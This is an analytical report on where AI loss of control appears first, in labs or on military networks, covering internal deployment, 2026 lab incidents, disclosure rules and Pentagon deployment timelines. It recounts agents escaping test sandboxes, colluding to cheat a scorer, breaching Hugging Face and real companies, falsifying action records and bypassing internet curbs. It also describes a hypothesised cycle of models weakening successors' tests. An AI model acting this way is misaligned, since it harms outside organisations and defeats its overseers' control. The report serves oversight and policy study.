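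People still make the important decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior staff at the labs set the research priorities and decide whether to approve a large training run or release a model. AI agents are starting to make some of the lower-level decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful part left to a person was choosing the overall direction. People may also have less control than their formal authority suggests. In 86% of cases in a trial by Anthropic researchers, participants chose the option that their AI agent had covertly been told to favour. The size of the agent's influence depends on how often they would have chosen that option without it.

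Pistillo and colleagues fear what they call a misalignment cycle. Suppose a lab trains a model that has a hidden goal but passes the safety tests. The lab uses it to prepare training data for the next model and to help run that model's tests. The first model skews the data so that its successor has a similar goal, or weakens the tests so that nobody notices a fault. The lab then gives the same job to the successor, which is more capable and harder to catch. If this happened, the loss of control would begin inside the company and might be noticed only several models later, perhaps after a military had bought one.

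The cycle could more plausibly let misalignment go unnoticed than carry one hidden goal through generations of models. Developers cannot reliably give models the goals they want, so a misaligned model would probably struggle to pass on its own. Weakening a safety test would be much easier and could let a misaligned successor through, but the successor's goals need not match those of the model that helped it. Pistillo and colleagues present the cycle as a possibility and do not claim that it has happened. Apollo might gain work from the independent checks they recommend.

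Until recently, Anthropic's statements about its own pace were good evidence that delegation had changed less than the figures for code suggest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read, where it put its central estimate just below double and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

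METR's November assessment makes it harder to rely on that statement. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the speed-up is hard to see without the unreleased models. If so, anyone who follows only public releases, as most governments presumably do, would probably have missed it.

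METR also found that human researchers remain in control and that most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

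Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued, however, that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

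### Will the most capable models stay inside?

A lab that finds a model very useful for research has a reason not to sell it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and asked whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought the decision would depend on the company or on government intervention. In a looser count, 17 of the 25 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

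The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Ten researchers pointed to limited computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One estimated that $100,000 of computing was worth perhaps $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others expected labs to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models that had learned from it. In ten interviews, the need for revenue came up as a reason to release models. A startup founder said that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that sales are growing.

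The study is small, and the sample is probably skewed towards people who already took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. Of the 25 who agreed to take part, ten were found through personal contacts and recommendations. The team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Events since then partly support each side. Anthropic has unreleased models that are stronger than its public ones, but it also sells new models every few months, and it said it held back Mythos Preview for security reasons.

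When these researchers spoke of internal models, they generally meant models withheld from the public, but not necessarily from government agencies. Government intervention came up in seven of the interviews as something that might stop labs from keeping such models to themselves. One researcher expected the FBI to raid a lab that tried. An intelligence agency or a military could therefore get a model that never reaches the market, and public release dates would not show this.

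### What the labs must disclose

Lawmakers have begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. Under California's SB 53, a developer of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. The EU's AI Act does not explicitly say whether it covers internal use, but the code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, requires them to protect against models that try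 to copy themselves out of the company and to tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop or test other models.

Delaney and colleagues think these rules leave companies wide discretion over what to report. Pistillo and colleagues find that the rules mostly don't require companies to show how much review and decision-making agents have taken over. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, as Anthropic now does voluntarily.

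## Has control already been lost, and where?

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the documented cases began in training runs or safety tests. If Pistillo and colleagues are right to call these cases bounded loss of control, the incidents are the best evidence so far that control fails in the labs first. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agents did, how hard they were to stop, and whether the public would have heard about similar failures on a military network.

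### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case began with a hacking test at OpenAI. In July, agents taking the test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, played a smaller part. Both ran with fewer safeguards than models released to customers, because the test measures what a model can do without them.

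The trouble had started two months earlier, in training, when an agent left a note in a shared software store on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI intended most of these agents to work alone and without internet access, but over the following weeks they turned the store into a message board and found a way online. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next security incident did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

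That incident came on 4 July, when heavy use by the agents brought the store down. OpenAI closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the store and resumed its tests. By 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild, agents were back online and had set up a new message board. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments.

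In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before July, 198 of its 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck began looking for help on outside services. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also went back into OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster.

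Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, announced its involvement the next day, and quarantined the research model's weights.

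Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a general way to get the answers within about four hours, but their reasoning raised the risk that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

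OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, and by August it was calling the behaviour misaligned. A system can be misaligned without malice. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no malicious intent and that the models were only trying to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical report thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group. Others refused to take part. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted permission.

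METR rarely saw agents try to deceive people, although in more than 7% of the transcripts agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. Nearly all its data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI for information about the earlier message board and the later intrusion into OpenAI's research cluster.

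### Tests with an accidental internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All three happened during exercises in which a model attacks an imaginary network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the tests.

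Three different models responded in different ways.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
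- An internal research model, which Anthropic does not plan to release generally, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic dates the earliest of these incidents to April. By June it had published the safety documents that accompany the releases of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so both models may have been unreleased at the time of the tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The company stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it started the review.

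That review missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had accidentally broken its intended target, which made the task impossible. The model tried eight times to quit and could not. It then gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and viewed one person's personal information. OpenAI also blamed its incident partly on impossible tasks that agents had no safe way to abandon.

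In July Anthropic thought the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. By 31 August its view had changed, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

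In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given agents internet access, so misconfiguration cannot explain what happened. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI reported two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's testing. In one, the model reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public view. AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and thought this might have contributed. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in such tests.

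### Other companies and smaller cases

Pistillo and colleagues also count incidents at Google and Meta. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. BBC News reported that Meta was the latest firm to say its AI had hacked another company. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside testing firm in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If Irregular's set-up contributed to several of these incidents, they are weaker evidence of how often labs lose track of their models than the number of companies suggests.

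BBC News also reported that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and described it as a world first. Pistillo and colleagues trace this case, like the others, to internal deployment, a term they use to cover training and testing as well.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

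Anthropic has since published milder cases from its tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, worked around limits on access to data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, and that OpenAI's agents had unplanned contact with the websites of the US financial regulator and the Census Bureau.

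### Did anyone lose control?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a figure for the damage, and nothing in their accounts suggests it came close to $1.4 billion, the playbook's boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control. By that measure, every case whose details are public is a deviation.

| Case | Setting | Model | Who noticed | How it ended | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Internal test, after warning signs in training | Mainly an unreleased research model | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model | Deviation by damage, arguably bounded |
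| Anthropic's four intrusions, from January | Outside firm's tests, online by mistake | Opus 4.6 (early version), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model | Anthropic, in later reviews | Anthropic found them after the runs and stopped its cyber tests | Deviation |
| AISI's tests, reported in August | Government test, online by design | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | AISI stopped giving agents internet access as standard | Deviation |
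| OpenAI's training run, September | Training | A model in training | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the run | Deviation |
| Anthropic's milder cases, published in October | Tests and internal use | Several, including Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | Anthropic restricted internet access in testing | Deviation |

Pistillo and colleagues reach a different answer because they describe bounded loss of control as covering events that *could* do great damage and that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. The playbook, from the same organisation, sorted its scenarios by estimated damage. An incident that could have been very harmful but was not can therefore be a bounded loss of control under Pistillo and colleagues' description and a deviation under the playbook's.

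The Hugging Face incident is the strongest candidate for bounded loss of control. OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed almost immediately. For the next 11 days the company did not know that its agents were attacking other systems, so it could not direct or stop them. In the ordinary sense, OpenAI temporarily lost control. Once it found the agents, it began shutting them down the same day, which is closer to the playbook's idea of a deviation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that makes loss of control a real possibility.

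The case for loss of control is weaker in Anthropic's tests, because the testers had told the models that everything was simulated, and the models caused harm by acting on that false information. This explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real. But no Claude model in these tests tried to escape or resisted being stopped.

### Military failures on the public record

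The best-known military AI failure of 2026 took place in the spring, during the war with Iran. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, according to four anonymous sources cited by CNN on 18 September (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The intelligence came from the special operations command for the Pacific, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it out, and commanders treated it like any other report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military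 to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation.

This was not a loss of control, since the chatbot only answered a question and people made every later decision. They could have stopped at any point, and eventually did. The failure was that several people trusted a false answer in a report that looked official. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, similarly called the chatbot the wrong tool for the job in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

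The same article relays a Bloomberg report on the US strike of 28 February that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, about 123 of them children. Officials told Bloomberg that Pentagon investigators had found that outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on the Maven system contributed. Lynch cautioned that old data can cause such mistakes without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad map information.

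These two cases were probably more dangerous than anything that happened in the labs. The school strike killed people, and an armed boarding of a Chinese ship could have escalated into a conflict between two nuclear powers. Both came before the attack on Hugging Face. In the public record, the labs were first only in failures where an AI system itself acted outside its operators' control, not in grave failures to which AI contributed.

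### Which failures become public

That ordering may partly reflect who publishes. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and described what it found, while no armed force has published a comparable search. The Chinese ship case became public months later, and only because four people spoke to CNN. They also said that comparable errors had happened before. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, neither the Pentagon nor the command involved commented, although The Western Journal attributes an account of the case to the Pentagon.

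The companies do not disclose everything promptly either. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the group published its findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Companies may also have reasons to publicise incidents. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, warned in SC Media against using such incidents for marketing and fundraising.

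When agents break out onto the public internet, outsiders can notice. Hugging Face saw the intruder before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the wiki posts. An agent that misbehaved on a classified network would leave its traces on government computers, seen only by people with a duty to keep quiet. Sullivan's point that classification hides errors applies even more strongly to such a failure.

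If each serious failure of control on a classified network had a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* failures became public would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 59% for five failures and 12% for 20. The 10% is invented, but at anything like that rate, the absence of public reports would be good evidence against dozens of hidden failures but poor evidence against a few.

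Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. The known incidents happened where companies were running large numbers of very capable agents on hard hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards and with some route to the internet. OpenAI later found that its production set-up could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such tests. Labs have to run these tests to learn what a new model can do, while an armed force that mostly uses finished products has less reason to.

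### The October 2026 incident practices

The US government's first detailed guidance on such failures is also aimed at developers, and will probably widen the difference in reporting. On 16 October, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA. The agencies were the NSA, the AI testing centre CAISSI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. CISA said the practices were particularly meant for high-risk systems that are not public, including agents that developers have not yet deployed and that have reduced safeguards.

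The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. Unlike the playbook, it requires no minimum amount of damage. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are a less clear case, because the models had instructions to attack something and nobody had told them where to stop. The Chinese ship case does not qualify, because the chatbot did what the analyst asked.

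The practices cover five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

- Before a run, developers should give agents only the access they need, test the controls and have outside auditors check them.
- During a run, they should watch for agents that go out of bounds, and have a policy for shutting them down.
- Afterwards, they should preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and confirm that monitoring and containment work before they restart anything.
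- They should share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

OpenAI's account suggests that some of this would have helped. The company had software that monitored its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false.

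ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies adapted the practices from NIST's guidance on cybersecurity incidents. The practices are voluntary, so the public record will still depend on what companies choose to share. Details that companies give only to the NSA may never become public. METR wants independent investigators to have much more access. The Decoder reports that METR thinks they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

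### How far the record supports "labs first"

There is good evidence that dangerous behaviour by the newest models appears first at the labs. An unreleased model drove the attack on Hugging Face, and unless OpenAI had secretly shared it, no military could have lost control of it first. Harm can also begin before staff use a model for real work, because OpenAI's agents were already evading restrictions during training in May. Measuring the lag from first internal use therefore understates how long a lab is exposed to a new model before a military is.

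There is much less evidence that the danger is confined to that interval. Mythos 5 misbehaved in a government's tests as well as in a contractor's. The faults Anthropic identified, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, come from training, so a customer who receives the same model also receives its faults unless the developer corrects them or the safeguards on the released version hold.

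## How long does a frontier model take to reach military networks?

A military can inherit a model's faults only after it receives the model, and the Pentagon must first approve the model for one of its networks. Where the dates are known, models have reached a US defence network between zero days and about 14 months after their public release, although people often describe the armed forces as years behind the companies. Building a model into military work takes longer.

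### How a model gets onto a defence network

AI companies run their largest models in data centres, so the Pentagon's checks begin with the cloud service that hosts the model. FedRAMP, a government-wide programme, sets security rules for the cloud services that federal agencies use. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, adds military requirements and gives each service an impact level, which limits how sensitive the data it handles can be.

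Level 2 covers information the public may see. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified data that still needs protection, such as maintenance schedules. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and level 7 covers highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls "level 7" a semi-official term.

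Even after the cloud service is approved, nobody can use it until an official in the organisation that wants the system signs an authority to operate, which accepts the security risk on the organisation's behalf. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that one authorization can take 12 to 18 months. They cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a wait of less than six months. Congress has written into law that one military service should be able to rely on another's approval, but the second often repeats the whole review. Reviewers examine a fixed configuration, while companies update their models every few months, so a version can be obsolete before it is approved.

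Deploying a model on a classified network takes more work because the network has no connection to the internet. Ordinary customers send their questions to the company's data centre, where the company can replace the model overnight and watch for misuse. On a classified network, the company or a contractor has to install a copy of the weights, the software that runs them and enough chips inside an approved facility. Staff with security clearances must then maintain the system and install every new version the same way. Kane and Chaudhry say a clearance takes most of a year. Accrediting a computing facility that the Pentagon owns takes six to 18 months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex.

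A company can avoid much of this wait by putting its model on a platform that already has approval. In 2024, Anthropic reached secret networks this way through Palantir, the defence software company that makes Maven. Palantir already had an accredited level 6 environment, so Anthropic did not have to build one.

The long wait is for an authority to operate, which settles whether a system would endanger the network that hosts it, not whether the model is misaligned. Kane and Chaudhry treat checking whether the system does what the vendor claims, and how it fails, as a separate test that the Pentagon lacks the staff to run. The Pentagon relies largely on benchmarks supplied by the vendors. A delay still gives some protection, because the lab and its other customers have longer to discover a fault. A military that receives a model on release day gets it before those customers have spent months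 using it.

### The dates so far

| Model or service | Public release | On an unclassified military network | On a classified network | Lag from public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | From June 2023, in trials through Microsoft's government cloud | Early May 2024, on a top-secret cloud | About 3 months unclassified, 14 months classified |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Never on GenAI.mil | November 2024, through Palantir | Under 5 months |
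| Gemini for Government | Depends on the version | 9 December 2025 | Google signed an agreement in April 2026; no start date announced | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | No date announced | 0 days unclassified |
| ChatGPT and Grok, military versions | Depends on the version | 31 August 2026 | In use in Maven by September 2026 | Unknown |
| Models from eight companies | Various | Not covered | Agreements on 1 May 2026; no start dates announced | Unknown |

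Microsoft spent 18 months building an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and put GPT-4 on it in early May 2024. In theory about 10,000 people could use the model, but the agencies still had to test and accredit the service. This was about 20 months after OpenAI's staff first had the model, including six months of internal use. Less than two weeks after the classified deployment, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o.

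Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced in November 2024 that defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on Palantir's platform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's most capable model, had been public for less than five months.

Military users gained large-scale unclassified access to commercial models through GenAI.mil, a platform run by the Pentagon's AI office. The department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). GenAI.mil launched with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and officials promised that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would soon follow (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was never added because the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use.

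ChatGPT took much longer to arrive than promised. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on 9 February 2026 that it was joining the platform. In June, it was promising a debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Staff got access on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the wait to months of security testing. DISA and the NSA both take part in such tests, a former defence official told Defense One, whose account appears in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

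ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government are services that can run different models over time, so their launch dates don't show how long any particular model took to reach military networks.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the clearest case of a short lag. In *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Joshua Marcuse describes the model's simultaneous release to consumers and the Pentagon as unprecedented. He expects simultaneous release to become normal. Marcuse discloses that he is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which sells Gemini to the government. The release date is easy to believe, but he has an interest in presenting the release as a turning point.

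Google's same-day release may not be typical. Flash models are Google's smaller, faster models, so the release does not show that the Pentagon gets the most capable model on the first day. Google was also updating a service that had run on GenAI.mil for five months, whereas OpenAI was installing one for the first time. The difference between Google's zero days and OpenAI's 203 suggests that most of the delay comes with a company's first installation, and that later models can follow quickly.

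On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on networks at levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement did not specify models or start dates. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, so 1 May is not the date any company's AI became available on these networks.

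Kane and Chaudhry count one authorised AI company on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks before May and eight afterwards. They seem to leave out Microsoft's top-secret GPT-4 service, so their count probably understates what was available earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* also reports that the department already had tools from OpenAI and SpaceX.

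By September some of these models were in classified use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's move away from Claude had finished "months ago". If so, ChatGPT or Grok probably reached soldiers on a classified system before it reached office staff on GenAI.mil. Classified networks are harder to supply, but a command that badly wants a model may get it sooner.

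### The 30-day target

The Department of War's official goal is to have the latest models "deployed within 30 days of public release". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set it in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, where he complained that the department could not keep working with models that were "months or years old". He ordered its AI office to arrange the 30-day deployment with vendors and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the one-month deadline, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

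Gemini 3.5 Flash met the target on the unclassified network. There is no public record of a model doing so on a classified one. Kane and Chaudhry note that the strategy left it to later guidance to explain how to meet the target, and that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They think the target could defeat its purpose, because soldiers who do not know how a model fails will learn not to trust it and work around it. Congress has authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee. The Pentagon had set up none of them when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August, although the deadlines had passed.

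The target also leaves the lab's lead in place, because the 30 days start at public release. If a lab keeps a model internal for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the Pentagon takes the full 30 days after release, the military gets it a little over ten weeks after the lab's staff did. If the internal period were six months, as with GPT-4, the gap would be seven months. If the lab never releases the model, the 30 days never start, and the government can get it only by private arrangement, as the NSA did with Mythos Preview.

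In a memo of 27 October, Michael ordered a Pentagon review of how to speed up approvals for classified networks, according to MeriTalk. An advisory board will examine whether the armed services and intelligence agencies could share a single security authorization, what buildings and computing equipment companies need, and how vendors can get accounts and reach customers' data on classified networks. It will also consider whether purchasing rules suit commercial services. The review has to begin by 26 November and can last 12 months or longer, so its recommendations may not arrive until late 2027. Hegseth had already ordered officials in January to clear such obstacles.

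### Opening a model and working with it

More people have access to GenAI.mil than to almost any other workplace AI system. It had more than 1.3 million users by 1 May 2026, five months after its launch. Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million by 2 July, and the Pentagon reported more than 1.7 million on 31 August. Growth seems to have nearly stopped over the summer, although the rounded figures could hide some of it.

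Marcuse calls these people "active" users, but the Pentagon counts "unique" users, who may have logged in only once. Not all of them chose the platform, as the Navy ordered its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to Military Times.

An anonymous US official, however, told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no API, the interface that lets other software call a model, so the official could not build agents on it or connect it to an email inbox.

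This is one person's estimate, and the official was presumably not doing sensitive government work at home. The estimate also conflicts with other accounts of GenAI.mil. Marcuse reports that users have built 100,000 agents with little or no code, and in May the Pentagon claimed hundreds of thousands. The official may have meant agents that can act in other systems, rather than chatbots with saved instructions, in which case all three accounts could be true.

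Simple access can still save a lot of time on documents. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, according to Pentagon testimony to Congress cited by Military Times. The job usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. But staff cannot use a platform limited to unclassified data in most operations, and neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI intends them to use it for combat. Hegseth's strategy called for GenAI.mil to offer models at every classification level.

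Connecting a model to military data raises a further difficulty, because its answers can be more sensitive than any of the documents it reads. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example in which an organisation lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected. A user asks which units will be least ready in the next 60 days, and someone then has to decide who may see the answer and on which network. Poor classification also makes data too hard to share. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, complained in an October memo that outdated procedures trap vital data in "stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov.

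### Eight barriers to integration

Steckler (2026) sorts the obstacles into eight kinds in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as his main case.

| Barrier | Example | How it applies to AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models small enough for a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Language models still invent facts |
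| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though units had begun leaving the drones at home | Commanders may resist delegating decisions |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Approvals and purchasing rules slow each new system |
| Political obstacles | For over a decade, congressional committees have stopped the Air Force retiring a surveillance drone | Companies, their employees and the Pentagon dispute how it may use their models |
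| Industrial challenges | One maker says drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, because weapons cannot use Chinese parts | Data centres need chips, power and permits |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy could not operate it until 2019 | Tests are cheaper, but realistic ones are hard to design |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis | Units need training and doctrine before they trust a tool |
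| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Tools that do not use force need fewer approvals |

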